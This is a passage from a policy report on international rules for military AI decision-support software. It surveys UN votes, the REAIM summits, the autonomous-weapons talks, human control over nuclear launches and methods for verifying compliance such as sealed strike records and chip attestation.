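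The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for a rule on decision-support systems, because it restricts a purpose rather than the technology. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept lasers that measure distance and guide bombs, and they may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. The rule does not depend on a laser's power or wavelength, so new designs have not made it obsolete. States could similarly keep language models in their headquarters but exclude them from one task, such as judging whether a nuclear attack has begun.

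The comparison is less encouraging in one respect, because states banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them, so no soldier had to change how he fought. Scharre and Lamberth expect early bans to be easier for this reason, although governments may hesitate to give up something whose value they do not yet know. In the United States, AI in conventional targeting has clearly passed this early stage. AI in nuclear warning may not have, but there is too little public information to be sure.

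The submarine is a closer match for conventional targeting. Under the international rules in place before both world wars, a submarine was supposed to warn a merchant ship and protect the crew before sinking it. The submarine had to surface to do this, which made it easy to ram or shoot. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat approaching submarines as hostile. In the Second World War, a merchant crew with a radio could also report the submarine's position. Germany began each war with some restraint but later abandoned it. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

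A rule that officers must study each target for ten minutes could fail in the same way. The delay would matter little in peacetime, but a commander under missile fire might watch the enemy's launchers drive away during the review. The rule would be hardest to obey when the fighting was worst, and the enemy could exploit the delay.

Keeping AI out of nuclear warning would create less of this pressure, since officers already have other ways to judge an alarm and a wrong judgement could destroy their own country. Speed still matters, because leaders may have only minutes to decide. A ban would be easier to keep if staff at the warning centres still practised working without AI.

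## What governments have agreed and refused

Governments have agreed on no binding rules for how a headquarters may use decision-support software, although the laws of war apply to every strike the software helps to plan. Since 2023 they have signed voluntary texts, voted for more talks and argued over a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not cover most decision-support software.

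### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The text explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it promise to train users against automation bias, test systems throughout their working life, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China, Russia and Iran had not. The first version also committed states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that commitment from the second.

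Washington announced the declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, signed the summit's short call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. A second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". About 60 states, including the United States but not China, supported it.

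The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, won much less support. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its recommendations, and that neither the United States nor China did. The signatories agreed that governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail, and that armed forces should document their decisions so that an investigator can later establish who was responsible.

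These requests are modest, so their content probably does not explain why so many states declined. The United States had supported similar ideas in 2023 and 2024, under a different president. The war with Iran cannot explain the US refusal either, because the summit ended about three weeks before the first strikes.

Even people who want common rules disagree about what role humans should play. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, told the summit that the principle of a human always triggering a weapon no longer holds, even for conventional systems. Denise Garcia, a member of an expert commission that the Dutch government set up, wanted states to outlaw AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next summit will take place in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik.

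### Votes in the General Assembly

Since 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea have proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain each year to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The full Assembly then votes on the texts the committee approves, but its resolutions do not bind any armed force.

States adopted the first of these texts, later numbered 79/239, to encourage each other to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, including miscalculation and an arms race. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

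In 2025 the United States changed its vote on the UN's military AI resolution from yes to no. In practice, that year's text, resolution 80/58, arranged a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. But *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation as warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards centralised control of a critical technology. Washington seems to have objected less to the meeting than to what might come of it. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the text in committee. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5.

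The committee approved a third text on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It is unclear who opposed it, but at most 22 of the UN's 193 members voted against it, abstained or stayed away.

The plenary result is also unconfirmed. The Assembly adopted one of the committee's texts, on nuclear disarmament, on 3 December, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. It usually deals with all of these texts within a few days, so it may well have adopted the AI resolution too.

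The table shows how the main states voted in committee. "Not against" means a state voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. The row for 2023 comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

| Committee vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | Israel | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Not against | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
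| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | Against | Not against | Not against | Not against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166–5–5 | Against | Against | Against | Not against | Not against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | Against | Against | Against | Not against | Not against |
| Military AI, 2026 | 171 for, rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

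The large majorities are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because most of the states in them probably have no system like Maven and so gave up nothing by voting for more talks. The United States, Israel and Russia, which have all used targeting software in recent wars, voted no in 2025.

### What states said in Geneva and New York

The informal meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, four months into the Iran war. Unlike most earlier UN talks, it dealt directly with Maven and with software that recommends courses of action to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants feared escalation and civilian deaths because faster decisions leave less time for human judgement.

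Participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, though most wanted to keep talking. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. The United States, the main user of these systems, did not attend, so other governments could not ask how much time its officers spend checking each target.

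The meeting could still lead to something more permanent. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) suggest that a single forum could replace the current separate initiatives, but they expect that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. The structured dialogue approved in October may be a step towards such a forum.

The First Committee's debate that month showed the same divisions. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. The United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, PressAfrik reports.

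China is publicly more open to international rules. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Fu accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly.

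China's interest in cooperation also concerns access to technology. In December its foreign ministry welcomed the Assembly's adoption of a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology and condemned the "abuse" of export controls, according to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026). China supports limits in general but has not backed every specific text. It backed the REAIM call to action in 2023 but neither of the later, more detailed documents.

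Russia supports some international agreements on digital technology. In October it promoted a binding treaty on cybersecurity based on national sovereignty. In November it won a committee vote on its own AI resolution, which does not cover military uses, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. Its objection is therefore specifically to binding rules on how its armed forces use AI, at least while it is fighting in Ukraine.

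Iran's position is harder to establish. It abstained on the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and did not vote against either of the first two texts on military AI. As the target of the American campaign, Iran might gain from limits on software like Maven. But strict rules on autonomous weapons could hurt it if it wants drones that find their own targets when an enemy jams their signals.

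### Two more years on autonomous weapons

The talks closest to producing a treaty concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. After more than ten years of discussion, the convention's 128 parties, which do not include Iran, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next.

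About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). China has supported a narrower ban for several years. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One criterion, for example, was that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts.

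The conference works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). In practice the parties already knew who would object, and supporters of a treaty spent the week weakening the text to satisfy the objectors.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft contained weaker alternatives, such as to "consider and formulate" an "instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three the text contained neither,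 and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold campaigns for a treaty, so he has reason to present the result as a defeat. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement, but he too said that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

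A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open". It is one of several reports that also describe the disappointment of humanitarian groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the parties have not ruled out a treaty, but Russia or the United States can still block one in 2028.

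Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the 1980 convention and let the objectors stay out. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported a General Assembly text in October, up from 156 the year before. The Red Cross says that those 163 states called for negotiations.

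Both treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel have joined neither. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. European members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to leave if Russia did not join, since they would be giving up weapons that Russia kept.

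### Why decision support largely falls outside these talks

The November conference dealt only with autonomous weapons. Anews notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. An officer who approves a strike in Maven has at least the target's location and description on a screen. Because a person selects the target, the software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even if it proposed the target, ranked it and chose the missile.

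Suppose a decision-support system recommends a strike on a rocket launcher at a crossroads. If an officer approves the strike and a missile flies to those coordinates, no autonomous weapon is involved. If the officer instead sends a drone to search the area and attack any launcher it recognises, the drone is an autonomous weapon. A treaty could restrict the drone without changing how the headquarters decided where to send it.

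Some states may still want the new instrument to require real human judgement and not just a quick approval. Such a requirement could indirectly affect decision support, but it would have to overcome Russia's objections. According to Løvold, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots already includes AI in the targeting cycle among its concerns.

A treaty on autonomous weapons, however strict, would not have prevented the strike in Minab, which did more than any other event in the Iran war to make AI targeting controversial. That strike involved cruise missiles that people had approved. The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI do cover decision-support systems, but they commit states only to further discussion.

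### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have come closer to agreement on nuclear weapons, although they have chosen different words for what humans must control.

| Text | What humans should control |
|---|---|
| Statement by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
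| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would allow a decision-support system to tell a president that missiles were on their way and recommend a response within six minutes, as long as the president gave the order. The 2022 statement is stricter because it also covers actions that inform the decision.

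The Lima statement was nonetheless the first time the two leaders had jointly endorsed the principle, and China had accepted few nuclear commitments with the United States. The statement was political and included no means of checking compliance, and the US president left office two months later. Both governments were willing to endorse the principle in public, but the statement does not describe how either uses software in its warning centres.

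Mexico tried to extend the principle to all nuclear-armed states in 2025 with a resolution demanding human control where AI is used in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

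Those six may accept human control over nuclear launches but refuse to let the Assembly make demands about their most secret systems. Britain, France and the United States had promised such control in 2022, in terms nearly as broad as the text's. The text also linked human control to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, which these states have long resisted discussing on the Assembly's terms. The vote suggests that they will be reluctant to give outsiders any say in how they apply the principle.

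On 4 December 2026 in New York, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the demand that nuclear-armed states ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. A separate treaty lets its supporters agree on a position without giving them a forum to question the governments that have the weapons.

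### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China than at the UN. The two governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Lima statement. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China, in its statement the next day, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

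The names may reflect different priorities. Superintelligence is a future danger that both governments can discuss without describing how their military headquarters use AI now. A dialogue on AI in general could cover targeting software, as well as chips and export controls, on which China wants concessions.

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information or contact meant to reduce misperception without limiting anyone's forces. The case of the Chinese cargo ship, which CNN had revealed a week before the announcement, shows its value most clearly. If American troops had boarded the ship before anyone found the chatbot's error, Washington could have used such a channel to explain the mistake within minutes, but only if an American official had admitted it quickly.

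Having a channel also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link. Chinese officials have tended to treat such contacts as a reward for good relations, while American officials want them most when relations are bad.

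The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November 2026. It is unclear whether they did, or whether either side has used the incident channel. Better evidence of progress would be a list of the incidents each government has promised to report, the names of the offices that would receive the calls, or a joint exercise in which staff practised explaining an AI error to each other.

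## Which rules could cover decision support, and how compliance could be checked

Under an incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing announced, each government keeps all its software and promises only to talk about serious errors. Stronger rules would change how a headquarters works or stop it from using software for some tasks. The table lists six rules, from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What it forbids | Cost to a state that complies | Easiest way to cheat |
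|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline and notification | Hiding an AI error that affects the other side | Embarrassment, clues about which system failed | Blaming a person, or not calling |
| Shared testing standards | Using a system that has not passed agreed tests | Later updates | Testing one version and fielding another |
| Records and review of strikes | Approving a strike without keeping a full record | Evidence that could incriminate its own officers | Leaving out some strikes |
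| Minimum time or second human check | Approving a target within seconds, or alone | Many more officers, missed targets | A second officer who always agrees |
| Exclusion from nuclear launch decisions | Letting AI output decide or shape a launch | Less time for leaders | Presenting AI output as an officer's own judgement |
| Ban on certain targeting uses | For example, software that proposes individual people as targets | Loss of a capability it may already use | Calling the target list an intelligence database |

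### What each rule would ask of an army

A hotline helps only if officials have useful information to share on it. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on remarks at the UN's Geneva talks in June 2026, Arguello recommends procedures for communicating about incidents, to make states more predictable to each other even where they don't trust each other. But Fujimoto and Benz warn that after an accident, a government may be unable to explain why its model failed or to promise that it won't fail again, so the other side may not believe it was an accident.

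Shared testing standards would set out what a system must do before officers rely on it, such as recognising decoys or flagging old target records. Two armies could use the same test without showing each other their models. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda that the UN's disarmament office wrote for the Geneva talks, asked governments which tests they use now and what limits those tests have. The main drawback is delay. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release, which a 60-day test would make impossible. States that buy their software could enforce a standard more easily than states that build it, because they can refuse to pay for a system that fails.

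The 35 states that signed the REAIM recommendations in 2026 already support record-keeping. Storage would be cheap. If a ten-minute recording of an officer's screen takes 100 megabytes, 1,000 approvals a day would fill about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Armies are more likely to worry about what the recordings would show than about storage. For the school in Minab, a recording could have shown how long anyone looked at the entry and whether they opened a recent satellite image.

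A minimum review time would require many more staff. Some Army leaders hope to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute minimum would occupy about 167 officers at once, and having a second officer check each decision separately would raise that to about 333. A 20-person cell could make at most 120 decisions an hour with the ten-minute minimum, or 60 if it also had to do the second check.

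Governments have mostly treated human supervision of decision support as an open question. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asked them what forms of supervision, override and "decision-validation" are necessary when AI contributes to decisions with strategic implications. In a joint report, SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, and the Red Cross examined who should control an autonomous weapon, when and how (SIPRI 2020). An army could ask the same questions about an officer who approves software's recommendations. A workable rule would probably exempt defence against incoming rockets, because they may land in less than ten minutes.

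A rule keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions has the most support from the governments that would have to obey it, although they word it differently. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites a 2023 American bill to block nuclear launches by autonomous AI. Such a law would still allow a president to order a launch on an AI system's advice.

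Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal: a moratorium on AI for the use of force, with decision support named as an example, until states have agreed on rules and effective safeguards. The campaign group also wants companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. Read literally, the moratorium would require Central Command to switch off Maven's targeting functions during a war, which no American government is likely to do.

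A narrower ban could follow the Red Cross, which has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For decision support, this would mean software could propose rocket launchers and radars as targets, but not individuals. The ban would cover Lavender as Yuval Abraham's sources described it, but perhaps not if it is only a database, as the Israeli military says. Any state could call a target list a database, so the ban would have to define what officers may do with the software's output.

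### Why violations are hard to see

Maven handles situation reports, supply planning and targeting on one platform, so an inspector who saw it being used to plan fuel supplies would learn little about whether it had recently been used for targeting.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to explain why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might discover.

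| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

The study covers 24 technologies, which it counts as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

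Anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so a ban would have needed close inspection. But by then much of the American military and economy relied on satellites, and the US government would not accept the risk of what inspectors might learn.

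Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same zone. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they left out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications, and decision-support software is probably one of these. Inspectors of decision-support software would also often have to tell apart two military uses in the same room, such as resupply and targeting, which is a problem their framework doesn't emphasise.

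States can sometimes make weapons easier to distinguish from other uses of the same technology. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections of both as part of a missile freeze, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets on large open pads, so the United States could tell them apart by satellite and stopped asking for inspections.

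*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar idea for AI from the researcher Hickey, who wants developers to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. For example, a state could run nuclear warning on separate computers, with separate staff and no connection to a platform like Maven. An inspector could then look for a forbidden connection, which is much easier than working out what a program does.

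Separate computers would not solve the problem of secrecy. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Suppose one state will sign only if inspections have at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, and its rival will sign only if they expose no more than 10 percent of its current targets. If inspections that catch 60 percent of violations would expose 30 percent of the targets, the two states cannot agree. They could agree if another method caught as many violations but exposed only 5 percent of the targets.

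A state that is complying with an agreement may still obstruct inspectors because it fears what else they would learn. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to its fear that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In their model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state complied, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. That is a good reason to look for monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible beyond compliance.

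### Sealed records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) discusses how a treaty body could check that humans still controlled each attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) describes a fuller method for armed drones, in which the army records every attack, keeps the recording and shows it to inspectors months later. A headquarters could adapt this method to record its target approvals.

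When an officer opens a recommendation, a recorder saves what appears on the screen, what else the officer opens, how long the review takes and what the officer decides. A program then calculates the recording's hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the recording changes. The army keeps the recording and gives the hash to an international body, which cannot reconstruct the recording from it. Months later, when the information would no longer help an enemy, the body asks for the recording and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the army has not edited the recording since handing over the first hash.

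If a record is very short, such as the single word "approved" or "rejected", the body could hash each possible word and see which one matches. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and revealing the number only when inspectors open the record.

Inspectors wouldn't need to open everything. Suppose a headquarters approves 10,000 targets a year and skips a required second check on 1 percent of them. If inspectors open 300 recordings at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is:

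1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the headquarters skips the check on only 0.1 percent of targets, the chance of detecting this falls to about 0.26. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting habitual skipping but likely to miss rare exceptions.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the recording was honest. Officers could stage a careful review after the real decision, or leave a strike out of the records. Altmann makes this harder for drones by putting a second recorder on the aircraft, so the times of the command and the attack have to agree. With decision support, the state under attack could list the places that missiles hit, and the attacker would have to produce a record for each. The rule would have to cover every strike, because a crater doesn't show whether software proposed the target.

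Outsiders could also look for signs of cheating. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests identifying autonomous weapons from the speed and scale of attacks, recovered drones, intercepted communications and military doctrine. For decision support, recovered wreckage would be little help because it wouldn't show how an officer chose the target, but the speed of attacks could help more. If 20 officers had to spend ten minutes on each target, they could approve only 120 an hour, so 500 strikes in an hour on trucks that had just moved would be very suspicious. The same number of strikes on bridges would not be, because the officers could have approved them weeks earlier.

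*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by ICRAC, a group of scholars who campaign for robot arms control, claims that such records, combined with inquiries into suspicious events, should be enough to deter violations. This seems too optimistic for a war that a state fears losing, because its government might accept later embarrassment in return for destroying an enemy's launchers immediately.

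Cryptography could also help verify lists of sites. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit to a complete declaration at the start but reveal its contents gradually, as inspections and diplomacy advance. Its example is North Korea's possible nuclear disarmament. For decision support, a state could seal a list of every headquarters that uses targeting software and open one entry at a time. If inspectors later found a headquarters that was not on the list, the state could not claim to have declared it.

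*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" that relies on zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that a declared list meets a limit, but not that the list is complete.

Computers calculate hashes billions of times a day, so this part of the method works. Altmann says the full scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. No army is publicly known to have used it to let a rival check its target approvals.

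### Inspecting people, data centres and chips

Rules on review times or second checks mostly govern what staff do, so inspectors could read the written procedures, count the officers on each shift and watch them work through an exercise with invented targets. Finding too few officers for the claimed number of reviews would be strong evidence of a violation, but finding enough would be weak evidence of compliance, since staff could follow the rules during the visit and return to their usual habits afterwards.

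Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal habits that may not show up in computer logs, such as officers not taking the second check seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that these sources can test loosely defined promises, whereas technical methods often test only narrow claims about a model. But few officers would report such habits to a rival's inspectors if the punishment was prison, and during a war their colleagues might see it as treason.

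*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for AI verification. It describes six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The checks would have to show whether states use declared computers as they claim and whether there are hidden ones. The layers are largely independent, so if a state defeated one, another might still catch it.

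Large data centres are the easiest part to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. It adds that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so inspection on this scale has a precedent.

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A headquarters could run a finished decision-support model on one server with eight chips. States might therefore be able to use declared data centres to monitor the training of new models, but they would learn little about how officers use existing models.

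Chip-based reporting would cover smaller systems. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip, and the chip checks that its basic software is genuine and can produce a signed report on its own state. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), using such features to confirm what a chip is working on still requires research. Each state would also have to trust the maker of its rival's chips. China is unlikely to trust reports from Nvidia chips in an American headquarters, and the same is true of the United States and Huawei chips in a Chinese one.

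A separate device could reduce the need for this trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would capture the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that it could be checked later. The paper presents a schematic design, not a tested product.

Zero-knowledge proofs could instead show that a declared model produced a particular answer, without anyone having to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs as the main obstacle. Repeating the model's calculation on several computers takes less computation, and works if at least one of them reports the correct result. For a military system, though, this could mean giving secret data to a second party.

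A chip could prove that it ran a certain model at a certain time, but even perfect technical evidence would not show whether the officer who read the answer thought about it.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes fill that gap by intercepting an order or recruiting someone in the room. They need no permission to do this, which is why states have often preferred agreements that they could monitor alone. Several Cold War treaties made such monitoring easier by forbidding the parties to interfere with each other's satellites. An equivalent for software is hard to imagine, because an army would have to leave its targeting network open to a rival's hackers.

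| Method | State of development in 2026 | What it could show about decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and interviews | In use for other weapons | Procedures, staffing, some bad habits |
| Intelligence collection | In use | Orders and real practice, unreliably |
| Sealed records | Hashes in daily use, full method untested | Whether officers reviewed the recorded strikes |
| Declared data centres | On paper for AI, in use for nuclear sites | Training of large models |
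| Chip-based reporting | Basic features on sale, workload checks in research | Which software ran |
| Network taps | Designs on paper for this purpose | Whether data traffic fits the declared use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | In research, very costly | That a declared model gave a certain answer |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that cheats could probably get round the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan also concerns technical rules, such as which tests a model must pass, and these are easier to check than a rule about human judgement.

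Detecting a violation is useful only if somebody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States tends to ignore violations in order to protect the agreement. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Evidence of a violation involving decision support would usually be less clear than evidence of a banned missile, so a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel would find it easier to do nothing.

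For technologies like AI, Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly expects future agreements to cover some actions that states should avoid in a crisis. Such rules require less inspection because outsiders can often see the results of an action. But outsiders discover a violation only after the damage is done, which is a serious weakness when the action is a nuclear launch.

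### A promise between two nuclear states

Suppose two nuclear states promise that no AI output will enter a launch decision without independent human confirmation. This promise would be stricter than the statement by Biden and Xi.

The word "independent" matters most, because an officer who sees "attack, 97 percent" on a screen and presses a button to agree has not confirmed the warning independently. It would be better for a second team that has not seen the software's conclusion to examine the original satellite and radar data. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with both kinds of sensor.

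An example with invented numbers shows the value of keeping the team separate. Suppose the software mistakes 1 in every 1,000 harmless events for an attack, and the team mistakes 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 harmless event in 100,000. If the team sees the software's answer first and accepts 90 percent of its false alarms, both will be wrong on 90 in 100,000, or 90 times as many.

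The procedure would miss more real attacks than either check alone, and it would leave less time to decide. If the software and the team each recognise 99 percent of real attacks, they will agree on only about 98 percent. Suppose a missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, the software gives its warning after 2, and the team finishes after 12. If the leader must give an order by minute 25, the promise leaves 13 minutes for the decision instead of 23. If a nearby submarine fires a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the team finishes only as the missile lands. A state that kept the promise would then have to absorb the first strike before it retaliated, which is tolerable only if enough of its weapons would survive.

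B could observe some of A's preparations. It could read A's public doctrine and, if A agreed, the order that set up the second team. Its officers could visit a training copy of the warning centre, check that the team's screens had no link to the AI system, and watch the team assess old data, such as the reflections that caused a Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983. Rivals have gone further than this. Russian officers sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado over New Year 2000 and watched missile-warning data, in case the millennium computer bug triggered a false warning. The two governments later agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow but never opened it.

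A could also offer evidence without waiting for B. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could show on its own that it was keeping to a limit on its missiles. The state would declare its silos in cryptographically protected form, and satellites would confirm that a sample chosen by a public random number was empty. A's warning centre could similarly publish the hashes of 100 exercise recordings and release five chosen by a random number. This would show that A had trained its staff in the procedure, though not that they would follow it in a real alarm.

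B could not see what happens during a real alarm. An officer on the second team might hear the software's assessment from a colleague. The "original" data might already have passed through an AI filter that removed whatever it classified as noise. A president might have read an AI-written report a week earlier and already expect an attack. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how easily this could happen. Even A would have to label AI-written reports to know whether it was keeping its promise.

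Sealed records would help only a little. After a false alarm, A could open its recordings to show B that the second team had worked alone. But a single breach could start a war, so checking a random sample gives little protection. The prospect of inspectors opening the recordings after a nuclear exchange would deter nobody.

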